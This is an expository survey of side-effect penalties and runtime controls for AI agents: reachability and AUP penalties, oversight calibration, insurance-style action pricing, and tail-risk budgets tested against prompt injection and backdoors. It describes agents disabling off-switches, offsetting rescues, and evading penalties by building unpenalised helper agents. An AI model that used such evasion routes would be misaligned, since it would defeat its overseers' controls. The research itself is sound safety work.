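A corridor of four squares shows the difference. The agent starts in square 1, with a box in square 2. It can push the box to the right but can't pull it back or climb over it. The agent and box have six possible arrangements, all of which the agent can reach from the start. The table uses γ = 1 and the starting arrangement as the baseline.

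| Final position | Arrangements still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| One push | 5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Two pushes | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |

Suppose the agent earns 1 point for clearing square 2 and another 0.1 for clearing square 3, and the penalty is subtracted once, at the end. With the unreachability penalty, the agent pushes twice if λ is below 1.1 and otherwise does nothing. No value of λ makes it stop after one push. With relative reachability, one push scores 1 − λ/6 and two pushes score 1.1 − λ/2, so the agent pushes exactly once if λ is between 0.3 and 6.

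But relative reachability is less sensitive to size than the corridor example suggests. Suppose a server holds 100 files and nobody can restore a deleted one. Deleting one file puts half of all combinations of existing and deleted files out of reach, for a penalty of 1/2. The second deletion adds 1/4, and the tenth adds less than 1/1,000. An agent that has deleted ten files can therefore delete the other ninety with almost no further penalty.

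Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, measures changes in what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could collect under goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises

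*r*(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*)/scale(*s*)

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

scale(*s*) = Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

Dividing by the scale makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant. In the corridor, there could be four auxiliary goals: the box in square 2, the box in square 3, the box in square 4, and the agent in square 1. Each goal counts as 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 if it can't. The first push rules out one of the four goals, so its penalty is λ/4. The second rules out one of the remaining three, so its penalty is λ/3, which is more than the extra 0.1 if λ is above 0.3. On the server, with one goal for keeping each file, each deletion has a larger penalty than the one before.

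The auxiliary goals needn't include what people want. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, on the theory that an agent that loses the ability to achieve some goals tends to lose the ability to achieve others. A robot that breaks a factory machine can no longer make most of the things the machine was for, and probably can't make what its owners will ask for next. If this theory holds, a designer can protect people's goals without knowing them, which is the best argument for impact penalties.

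AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If an agent expects someone to switch it off, disabling the off-switch would let it pursue far more goals than it could while switched off, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to that gain. The drawback is that AUP also penalises improvements that people would welcome.

### Three baselines and their faults

The starting state is the simplest baseline, but it makes the agent responsible for everything that happens after it is switched on. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to keep the world as it was.

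An inaction baseline fixes this by comparing the world with the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the task is to lift a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties, which researchers call offsetting.

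The stepwise inaction baseline, which AUP uses, compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalised once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. But comparing only one step ahead misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact after that step, and by the time it falls, the baseline includes the fall. The remedy is to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing more, once from the actual state and once from the baseline, and compare the two futures.

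Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices on small grids with an agent that learned by trial and error. In a third test, the agent had to move a box to reach its goal, and the shortest route irreversibly pushed the box into a corner. The table gives the results for relative reachability with γ = 0.99, counting only losses. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired behaviour, and "works" means a score at or near 1.

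| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | works | works |
| Vase | 0.98 | works | 0 | works |
| Box | 0 | works | works | works |

In two of the nine combinations, the penalty turned a mostly well-behaved agent into one that always misbehaved. Unreachability scored 0 on the box test with every baseline, as expected of a measure that is insensitive to size.

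For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of true performance that the agent never saw. This is a fair way to compare penalties, but the designer of a real system has no such measure. The tests show that each set of eight contained a good weight, but not that a designer could find it without that measure.

### AUP in gridworlds and SafeLife

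Turner and colleagues ran AUP on five grids they chose themselves. Each tested for one fault: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. AUP with a perfect model of the grid passed all five tests, while an ordinary agent passed two and relative reachability with an inaction baseline passed three. A version of AUP that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because it couldn't look far enough ahead.

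The tests also showed which parts of the design were necessary. AUP put the vase back when it used an inaction baseline, and it stopped the pallet and disabled the off-switch when it used a starting-state baseline. It also disabled the off-switch when the penalty covered only losses. The number of auxiliary goals mattered less, since five random ones were enough.

In these grids, reaching the goal ended the run and ruled out everything else the agent could have done, so finishing brought a reward of 1 and a penalty of λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished. Turner and colleagues found that, below that value, a designer could apparently lower λ gradually until the agent became useful, without the sudden jump that Armstrong and Levinstein feared. But Armstrong and Levinstein were warning about an AI much more powerful than these crate-pushing agents, and an experiment on this scale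 can't show whether they were right.

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a larger test, SafeLife, to measure side effects in a world with more complicated dynamics. Its environments are based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns while fragile green patterns stand nearby. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with where they would have been without the agent. *SafeLife 1.0* reports that agents trained only on the task did it well but caused a lot of damage.

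SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier grids, so nobody could compute the *Q*ᵢ exactly. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single auxiliary goal. They had the agent act at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress the agent's observations into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue this reward. It then trained on the actual task while λ rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1. The results below are relative to the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

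| Task | Side effects with AUP | Task reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 27.8% | higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | similar |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The 27.8% comes from the only task on which Turner and colleagues tuned their settings. A separate series of runs on that task, with the same default settings, gave just over half. The 39% is more impressive, because the task was new and the surroundings kept changing. An agent with a simpler penalty, which counted the cells that differed from their starting state, caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent on some of the static tasks but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, this agent wandered and usually earned nothing.

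Some of these results are hard to explain. Four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one, contrary to the results on the earlier grids, and the researchers could only guess why AUP sometimes raised the task reward. A λ of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and with larger values it stopped moving. In the main comparison, the researchers evaluated every agent on its training levels. When every run took place on a new level, side effects increased, although AUP still caused fewer than the agent without a penalty.

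### Why change is a poor stand-in for harm

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) surveys the problems these experiments left unsolved. The most basic is that a measure of change doesn't separate bad changes from neutral ones. In the paper's example, an AI runs a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. Suppose, with invented figures, that one process releases 10 kilograms of poison per tonne of product and another releases 30 kilograms of oxygen. With any positive weight on the penalty, the AI prefers the process that releases poison, and if the weight is high enough it closes the plant. A price on harm would favour the process that releases oxygen, provided somebody had identified which gas was toxic. The penalty would also discourage the AI from capturing carbon dioxide, even at no cost.

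The disk-space agent would face the same problem. A reachability penalty is correctly small for archiving, because people can restore the files. But the penalty would be larger for permanently deleting a thousand temporary files than for deleting the only copy of a contract. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, learned from human feedback, and a designer using AUP can choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value. Either change would help, but it would bring back much of the work of specifying harms that the penalty was meant to avoid.

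Doing nothing is also not always safe. If an agent driving on a winding road stops steering, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a stepwise baseline then includes the crash, so the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but someone has to define the equivalent for each kind of task.

The stepwise baseline removes good offsetting as well as bad. Lindner and colleagues borrow an example in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door and gets no credit for closing it. They suggest preventing the agent from undoing the consequences of its task, such as the rescue of a vase, while allowing it to undo the means, such as opening a door. This requires a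 causal model of the task, and it is unclear how to extend the idea to tasks without a definite end.

Simulated futures have their own problem if they assume that the agent does nothing after its current action. An agent that jumps is penalised as if it would never land. Similarly, taking a database offline for ten minutes of maintenance would incur the penalty for leaving it offline permanently.

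Another difficulty gets worse as agents improve. In a chaotic environment, any action changes a great deal, including next month's weather. An agent that can predict these changes in detail incurs a large penalty for every action. It therefore does nothing if λ is high, while a low λ barely restrains it from doing real damage. Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities might avoid this, since the agent's effect on the weather would be lost among all the other disturbances, but Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version in 2021.

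They also repeat the warning that lowering λ in steps can skip the useful range, and note that λ can be read as the shadow price of an implied limit on impact. They suggest treating a high penalty as a signal to ask a person, instead of subtracting it from the score. This seems easier than finding a perfect λ. The measure then only has to pick out unusual actions, and the person judges whether they are harmful.

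### Building a helper to avoid the penalty

Stuart Armstrong later raised an objection that applies even if the designer has the right measure of ability. In *Subagents and impact measures*, a series of posts, he considers an agent that builds a second agent that has no penalty and pursues the original task as hard as it can. AUP measures only the first agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, so a powerful second agent can avoid the penalty for both by keeping that ability constant.

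*Appendix*, a follow-up on how the helper could become powerful, describes one way to do this. The helper commits to act in a certain way if the first agent ever asks. The first agent never asks, but because it could, the commitment affects what the first agent is able to achieve, which keeps the penalty low.

The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting, but it also gives the first agent the strongest incentive to build a helper. Once the helper exists, it is part of the world in which the first agent does nothing, so the first agent can do nothing at every step and incur no penalty, whatever the helper does. An inaction baseline compares the world with one in which nobody built the helper. This makes evasion harder, especially for penalties like relative reachability that count only losses.

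One reply is that the helper's commitment to leave the first agent about equally able to pursue many different goals may rule out some of the most destructive plans. Nobody has shown how much it rules out, and a powerful enough helper could probably compensate for nearly anything it did. Others conclude that compact formulas won't be enough. People hold parents responsible for what a small child breaks, but less so for what a grown child does, and they need elaborate rules to draw the line. A robust impact measure might need similar detail.

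Turner distinguishes the idea behind AUP, that an agent shouldn't gain power over its surroundings, from the formulas meant to express it. Turner gave the idea an 85% chance of preventing catastrophe, assuming that catastrophes come from agents seeking power. Building an unrestrained helper is plainly a gain in power, so on this view Armstrong found a flaw in the formula rather than the idea. The distinction is reasonable, but a designer can only train an agent on a formula.

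Turner has also since rejected the assumption, behind much of this debate, that a trained agent takes its reward function as its goal. If rewards only shape the habits an agent picks up in training, an agent trained with AUP may never look for a loophole, but it may also not have learned to care about its impact.

### Calibrated Collective Oversight

A language model that answers email has no table of *Q*ᵢ values, and its operator cannot easily compute them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to such agents. Its method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several evaluators, which can be smaller language models, and adjusts λ while the agent runs.

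At each step the agent proposes some actions and gives each a score *U*. One of the options is a baseline action *a*₀, such as passing the decision to someone else. Each evaluator *i* then gives every action *a* a score *q*ᵢ(*a*), and the penalty is

Δ(*a*) = Σᵢ |*q*ᵢ(*a*) − *q*ᵢ(*a*₀)|

The system picks the action with the highest *U* − λΔ and then observes a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 means no harm. Finally it updates the weight:

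λ ← λ + η(loss − α)

Apart from having no floor at zero, this is the rule that finds a shadow price in training, with α, the average loss the operator will accept, as the limit. The evaluators don't have to agree on what the agent should do. They only have to score a dangerous action differently from the baseline. (Because the penalty uses absolute differences, an action that every evaluator considers better than the baseline also pays it.)

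The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After *T* steps, the average loss is exactly α + (λ_T − λ₀)/(η*T*), where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ_T the latest one. It can therefore exceed α for long only if λ keeps growing. Overman and Bayati assume that the baseline action never does harm and that every other action has a penalty above zero. If the numbers of states and actions are finite, there is then some weight λ̄ at which the agent always chooses the baseline. Losses stop there, so λ never rises above λ̄ + η, and

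average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/*T*

This holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. Reports of harm that arrive up to *D* steps late add at most *D*/*T* to the bound. Unlike a consistent bias, random errors in the reports average out.

Much depends on the assumptions. If every evaluator gives a harmful action the same score as the baseline, the penalty is zero and no value of λ will prevent the action. The operator also needs a baseline action that is always safe, which is the same problem as in the winding road example.

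Overman and Bayati tested the method on two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices such as stealing and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each option for harm, honesty, respect for autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was the available action with the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. Each setting had ten runs of 100 steps, with λ starting at zero.

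| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates are close to the targets in both games. In the first, the 15% target did not reduce the agent's reward, since the difference between 55.5 and 54.0 is well within the variation between runs. In the second, the agent lost between 21% and 27% of its reward, depending on the target. The method also stayed close to its targets in a test with a deliberately misaligned coding agent.

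The games were a favourable setting because Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations for every option before the agent chose. An operator with such a reliable detector could simply forbid the actions it flagged. The method depends more on its evaluators in harder cases, where nobody knows the harm until afterwards.

Overman and Bayati also compared the adjustable version with AUP at a fixed λ, on a grid where the number of animals in the agent's way changed with the seasons. The adjustable version earned a higher reward (70 against 62) at almost the same rate of harmful steps (22.9% against 22.5%). It did less harm in a sample summer walk (61 against 88) but more in a winter one (55 against 19). Its total harm over the two walks was slightly higher (116 against 107) because the loss counted only whether a step did any harm, not how much.

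A guarantee about the long-run rate of harm also allows frequent harm at the start. Overman and Bayati give an example with one harmful action and one safe one, in which the agent repeats the harmful action until λ is high enough to stop it. With the step size from the games (0.1), a target of 5% and a threshold λ̄ of 1, the agent does harm eleven times in a row. After that, λ drifts down until the agent does harm again, and this repeats about once every twenty steps for as long as the agent runs, so it keeps doing as much harm as the target allows. After a long enough safe run, the basic rule takes λ below zero, and the evaluators' concern then counts in an action's favour. An operator can prevent this by keeping λ at or above zero, which doesn't weaken the bound.

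Starting with a high λ avoids the early losses, as with the price on dropped tables, but not the later ones. An agent that destroys one irreplaceable database in 10,000 steps has a loss rate of 0.01%, far below any target in these experiments. Raising λ afterwards doesn't restore the data. Overman and Bayati accept that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and say it should complement monitoring of individual actions, which could block the deletion before it runs.

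## Pricing each action before it runs

Blocking a harmful action before it runs requires judging that particular action, and one way to do that is to put a price on it. The fullest proposal comes from Hao-Hsuan Chen, who works on insurance at National Chengchi University in Taiwan. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) sets out the mathematics, and *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) reports the experiments. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) adds rules against operators who try to underpay.

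The model is an insurer that sets money aside for each risk it accepts and stops accepting risks when the money runs out. Chen applies this to single tool calls. The agent never holds the passwords to the database or the payment system, so it can only propose an action. A gate then does the following:

1. It works out what the proposed call would do and puts it in one of seven classes.
2. It looks up the safe default for that class.
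3. It estimates how much riskier the action is than the safe default, which gives the price.
4. It compares the price with what is left of the budget.
5. If the budget covers the price, it deducts the price and runs the action. Otherwise it runs the safe default or passes the decision to a person.

Before an action runs, the gate checks that the relevant data hasn't changed since the price was quoted. This stops an agent from dropping a table full of data at the price quoted when the table was empty.

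### Seven classes of action

| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Count the rows in a table | The action itself |
| Additive write | Add a row, save an internal note | The action itself |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon below a set limit | The action itself |
| Modifying write | Update a row | Record the change without making it |
| Destructive | Drop a table | Log the proposed operation |
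| Large payment | Issue a refund above the limit | Draft it for a person to approve |
| External commitment | Email a customer | Pass the decision to a person |

The gate classifies each call by what it does, not by the tool's name. It checks whether the call binds an outsider, moves money or changes stored data, and whether anyone can undo the change. If a call fits several classes, external commitment takes priority, because an operator can put a figure on lost money but can't unilaterally cancel a promise to a third party. The limit between small and large payments stays the same whatever the budget. Otherwise an agent with a large budget could pass off large refunds as small ones.

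The operator has to accept the safe defaults in advance. The price is the risk of the action minus the risk of the default, so an operator who could choose the default after seeing the price would choose a risky one to lower it. The default should also preserve what the agent was trying to do, as saving a draft does when the action is sending an email.

Actions in the top three classes are free because each action is the same as its default, so the difference is zero, though reading draws on a separate budget. This lets routine work proceed, but it assumes that additions are harmless. A stray comment on an internal ticket, one of the violations in SABENCH, would probably count as an additive write, as would a wrong row in a payroll table, so the gate would run both without a charge. It would better handle the meeting invitations sent to outside partners, since those are external commitments.

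### How the gate computes a price

The price of action *a* is

price(*a*) = ρ(*L* if *a*) − ρ(*L* if *a*⁰)

where *a*⁰ is the safe default, *L* is the total loss by the end of the task and ρ is a measure of risk. If the result is negative the gate charges nothing, so an agent can't earn extra budget by making things safer. The losses can come from a simulator, a causal model of the environment or the logs of earlier runs.

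Both terms assume that the agent then follows the same policy. If that policy includes bringing a database back online after maintenance, the price covers only the downtime, unlike an impact penalty calculated as if the agent took no further action.

The simplest choice for ρ would be the expected loss. Chen mainly uses the entropic risk measure, which gives extra weight to large losses:

ρ(*L*) = (1/γ) ln E[exp(γ*L*)]

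The operator sets a positive number, γ. When γ is close to zero, ρ is close to the expected loss, and as γ grows, ρ approaches the worst possible loss. The table applies the formula to the disk-space agent's two riskier options and to a rare catastrophe, assuming that the safe default causes no loss.

| Possible loss | Expected loss | Price at γ = 0.001 | Price at γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old files: 1 in 10 chance of losing 20 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
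| Drop a table: 1 in 10 chance of losing 200 | 20 | 21.9 | 49.4 |
| Catastrophe: 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 2,000 | 2 | 6.4 | 1,309 |

Unlike an allowance on expected harm, this price distinguishes the first row from the third, which is an improvement for an operator who fears rare disasters. But making γ ten times larger makes the price of the catastrophe about 200 times larger, and the operator can't determine the right γ from the formula.

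The entropic measure also keeps judgements consistent over time. If one plan looks at least as risky as another in every situation that could arise tomorrow, it can't look safer today. Chen avoids a common alternative, the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes, because recalculating it at each step can break this rule.

An action has no single correct price. Chen points out that the price depends on the safe default, the agent's assumed later behaviour, the risk measure, the models of the environment and the accounting boundary, which is the set of actions whose harms the gate adds together. Two insurers could therefore follow the formula and quote very different prices.

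### The budget guarantee and its condition

Computing an exact price for every action would take too long, so the gate charges an estimate that is meant to be too high. Let *B* be the remaining budget and *ĉ* the estimate. The gate runs the action only if *ĉ* ≤ *B*, and then reduces *B* by *ĉ*, so the total charged never exceeds the starting budget *B*₀. It follows that

if P(every estimate ≥ the true price) ≥ 1 − δ, then P(sum of true prices ≤ *B*₀) ≥ 1 − δ

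where the sum covers the actions that the gate ran, and δ is the chance of failure that the operator accepts.

The arithmetic is easy, but the condition is hard to meet. It must hold for all the actions the gate evaluates together, not just on average. At γ = 0.01, if the estimator puts the chance of harm at one in a thousand when it is really one in ten, the price of the table drop is 0.6 instead of 49.4, and an agent with a budget of 1 can go ahead with it.

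One way to meet the condition is conformal prediction, which adds a margin large enough to cover, say, 95% of the estimator's past errors. The basic method works if new actions resemble the ones used to set the margin. They will resemble them less if the agent changes its behaviour in response to prices, and Chen says the gate then needs a version of the method that adapts as it runs.

The experimental paper gives a related guarantee about actual losses. Each step has a small permitted chance that the loss exceeds the charge, and these chances add up to a limit for the whole run. With a limit of 5% and twenty steps, an even split permits 0.25% per step. The charge for dropping the table must be at least 200, because any smaller charge would be less than the loss one time in ten. But the one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 2,000 is within the permitted 0.25%, so the guarantee would hold even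 if the gate charged nothing for it. The risk measure would normally produce a charge anyway, but the guarantee doesn't require one, so it is weakest for the rare catastrophes that an operator probably most wants to cover.

Chen doesn't claim that pricing makes outcomes safer overall, and gives three reasons why it might not. A charge on one action can push the agent towards another that turns out worse. There may be no safer substitute, in which case the agent refuses the job. And reducing the risk of each step doesn't always reduce the risk of the whole task.

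### The premium for irreversible actions

Chen also proves that irreversible actions have a price above zero under certain conditions. Consider an action that never turns out better than its safe default, according to at least one plausible model of the environment, and sometimes turns out worse by δ or more (here an amount of loss). If nothing the agent does later can recover the whole of δ, and the risk measure registers the difference, the action has a positive premium. The premium is the highest price that any of the plausible models gives:

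premium(*a*) = max over models *M* of [ρ_M(*L* if *a*) − ρ_M(*L* if *a*⁰)]

with zero as the minimum. Suppose one model puts the chance that colleagues need the table at one in a thousand, and another puts it at one in ten. At γ = 0.01 the premium for dropping it is 49.4, the higher of the two prices. This is a partial answer to the problem of wrong harm estimates, because a single optimistic model can't make a dangerous action cheap. It only works if somebody has included a model that is pessimistic enough.

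Precautions also lower this kind of premium. If the operator has a backup that cuts the possible loss from 200 to 10, the premium falls from 49.4 to about 1.

The theorem gives the sign of the premium but not its size, and its conditions nearly assume the conclusion by requiring the risk measure to reflect the extra loss. The second part is more informative. Permitting a new irreversible action raises the capital needed to cover the worst permitted action only if the new action is riskier than everything the agent may already do. An operator who already lets an agent drop database tables needs no more capital of this kind to let it delete old files, although each deletion still has its own price.

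### 360 replayed database runs

Chen tested the gate on a Postgres database with the language models GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model ran each of four scenarios 30 times without the gate, for 360 runs in total. The scenarios included clearing out stale data and making an emergency fix. Chen recorded every proposed action, then replayed the same proposals through the gate with different budgets. Because the proposals never changed, any difference in results between budgets comes from the gate, not from chance variation in the models.

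| Budget | Mean loss | Runs with a destructive action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 5,250 | 0 | 0% |
| 5,750 | 153.3 | 0% |
| 6,250 | 226.7 | 0% |
| 6,500 | 946.7 | 53.3% |
| 8,000 | 947.5 | 53.3% |

Raising the budget by 4%, from 6,250 to 6,500, made the mean loss more than four times as large. The gate prices dropping a table at about 6,400, so an agent can drop one with an unspent budget of 6,500 but never with a budget of 6,250. The extra loss of 720 is also what one would expect if 53.3% of runs lost another 1,350 each, the loss Chen assigned to a wrongly dropped table in a later test.

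Chen supplied both the prices and the losses, so the experiment shows that the software applies its price list correctly, but it can't show that the prices match real harm. An operator who only wanted to protect tables could get the same result by setting a cap of zero on dropped tables, without knowing that the threshold is near 6,400.

The gate was apparently still preventing about 12% of the loss at a budget of 6,500, although Chen reports that the loss at that budget matches the loss without a gate, to within a confidence interval of 894 to 996. The three models' mean losses without a gate were 987.5, 1,012.5 and 1,225.8 over 120 runs each, so the overall mean is about 1,075, which is outside the interval. An effect at this budget is plausible, because running every priced action that the agents proposed would have taken a budget of 9,602 on average and 28,089 at most.

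As Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AGENT-RISK*, replays of this kind also can't show what an agent would do after a refusal, because the logs come from runs in which no action was refused.

### Refunds, bookings and a live database

The most useful comparison between prices and caps comes from a simulated customer-service desk with five scenarios: an ordinary return, a suspicious refund, a small coupon, an address change and a request to delete an account. The simulator counts both wrongful payouts and wrongful refusals as losses, because wrongful refusals drive customers away. "Authority released" is the share of proposed actions that the gate lets through, weighted by class and, for payments, by amount.

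| Control | Authority released | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 302 |
| Static cap | 0.75 | 287 |
| Priced gate, budget 100 | 0.20 | 13 |
| Priced gate, budget 200 | 0.40 | 42 |
| Priced gate, budget 400 | 0.63 | 52 |
| Priced gate, budget 700 | 0.77 | 147 |
| Priced gate, budget 1,000 | 1.00 | 302 |

With a budget of 700, the priced gate released slightly more authority than the cap and had about half the loss. This is the best evidence in Chen's papers that prices can do better than a cap. The cap applied a single threshold to one quantity, while a price can also reflect whether a payment looks fraudulent or an action binds an outsider. But Chen reports only one setting of the cap, and an operator could presumably improve on it by setting a different cap for each class. The test also had only five scenarios, and Chen again chose the prices and the losses.

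Chen counted wrongful refusals as losses so that a gate couldn't score well just by blocking everything. Yet in the table, the loss rises each time the budget does, so an operator who wanted the lowest loss would choose the smallest budget listed and block most of the work. To justify a budget of 700, the operator needs to know what the extra work is worth, which the amount of authority released doesn't measure.

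Chen also ran the gate on 60 published transcripts in which GPT-4o handled retail and airline customers. In the airline transcripts, the loss rose from 25 to 356 when the budget increased from 500 to 750, because the larger budget allowed the agent to book reservations. Chen calculated these losses from the prices, so they can't be used to check the prices. They suggest that an operator can't reuse a budget from one kind of work in another. Running every priced action would have required an average budget of 400 in retail, 1,032 in the airline transcripts and 9,602 in the database runs.

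In a live test, the same three models worked on a real database with the gate in place. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed, and the other was to clear out rows marked as stale. With a budget of 500, the gate prevented the entire loss in all 30 runs. Dropping the table was priced at about 6,400 and changing the stale rows at about 5,750, both far over the budget, so the gate could hardly have failed, and a ban on both actions would have worked equally well.

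These two prices are also surprisingly close together. Wrongly dropping the table counted as a loss of 1,350, nearly twice the 700 for wrongly deleting the rows, but its price was only about 11% higher. Only a narrow range of budgets would therefore permit row changes but not table drops. Both prices were far above the losses they covered, so an operator willing to risk a loss of 1,350 would have to grant a budget nearly five times as large to allow the table drop.

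With a budget of 6,500, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 mini dropped the table in all five of their runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 dropped it in only two of five, for a mean loss of 540. In the other three runs it never proposed the drop, although it could have afforded it. The budget sets the most that an agent can do, and how much of that it does depends on the model. (What the models did after a refusal bears on how agents and operators game prices.)

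The benefit in all of these tests comes from refusing actions. An accurate price alone doesn't prevent harm, as Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) show in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. They set insurance premiums from records of what agents did and for whom. On simulated customers, this cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 but only changed who paid for the losses. On 1,000 real records of coding agents, they then used the same risk signal to trigger a review or move the work into an isolated environment before a risky action. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72%. These losses also came from the researchers' own rules, although expert reviewers accepted 295 of a sample of 300 without changes.

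### A shared budget for rare, large harms

Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety (Pan, Tian and colleagues, November 2026) makes its estimates differently, using an AI model and a set of rules to score the danger of each step. All steps in a task share a budget of 20 points. Before an action runs, the system generates 200 possible outputs for that step and scores each one. It then averages roughly the worst 5%, with the highest scores counting most, and compares the result with the remaining budget.

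If the action fits within the budget, it runs. Otherwise, the system returns to the previous state, rules out that action and prompts the agent for another. After three failed attempts, it gives a fixed safe reply and ends the task. Unlike Chen's gate, the system deducts the score of what actually happened, not the cautious estimate it used for the check.

The rules set a base score of 0.5 for a low-risk call, 2 for medium, 6 for high and 12 for critical. They multiply this by 0.8 for reading, 1.3 for writing, 1.8 for sending data and 2.2 for an irreversible action, and by a further 1.8 if the call involves an outside address. Personal data and alarming words in the tool's name raise the score further. By these rules alone, an irreversible high-risk call scores at least 13.2, so the budget allows one but not two. An irreversible critical call involving an outside address scores at least 47.5,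 which exceeds the budget. A low-risk read scores 0.4, so fifty reads would use up the whole budget.

Pan and colleagues tested the system mostly against attackers. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

| Type of attack | No defence | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in the request | 76.9% | 45.2% |
| Malicious instructions in data the agent reads | 48.6% | 29.7% |
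| Hidden trigger (backdoor) | 85.2% | 35.2% |

When there was no attack, the agent performed about as well with the defence (63.6%) as without it (61.8%). On AgentDojo, another test of planted instructions, the defence cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 47.5% to 3.9%, and the agent completed more of its tasks.

The extra weight on bad outcomes seems to matter a great deal. When the researchers replaced it with a plain average, attacks through the request succeeded 78.9% of the time across the four models, which is no better than having no defence. This is fairly strong evidence that a budget on average harm can miss what an operator cares about.

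However, the system can miss rare harms. An outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance has only about an 18% chance of appearing among 200 samples. More importantly, the samples are different outputs the agent might produce, not different outcomes of the same output. If the agent proposes the same command to drop a table in every sample, the 200 scores may be nearly identical, whether or not colleagues need the records.

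The tests also provide little evidence about honest mistakes. An agent that forwards the wrong one of Alice's two "Q3 Plan" emails uses the right tool and the right address, so the rules would probably give forwarding either email a similar score. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the system flagged 36.7% of harmless cases as risky, although the other defences flagged more. It missed 3.9% of the risky cases and needed 2.34 times as much computation as an agent with no defence.

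### Penalising risky tools in planning

A price can also act earlier, while the agent's route to its goal is still open. Risk-Aware Causal Gating, which Iyer and Babu (2026) introduced in June in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, controls which tools an agent can see at each step. Every tool has a description of what it requires, what it produces and how risky it is. A planning program looks for the route to the goal with the lowest value of

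number of steps + λ × total risk

where a low-risk tool counts as 0, a medium-risk tool as 1 and a high-risk tool as 4. Separately, a gate hides every medium- or high-risk tool until a trusted step has authorised its use. For example, the tool for sending an email stays hidden until the system has confirmed the recipient.

Suppose the disk-space agent can drop a table in one high-risk step, for a total of 1 + 4λ. Archiving takes three steps. If the only risk is a medium one in the last step, removing the originals, the total is 3 + λ. The planner chooses archiving when λ is above 2/3.

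Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 office tasks, 80 of them designed to make a risky tool tempting. In the attack tests, they used a simulated agent that obeyed any malicious instruction if it could see the necessary tool. Every attack succeeded when all tools were visible, and 25% succeeded with a planner that ignored risk and had no gate. No attacks succeeded with the gate at any value of λ they tried.

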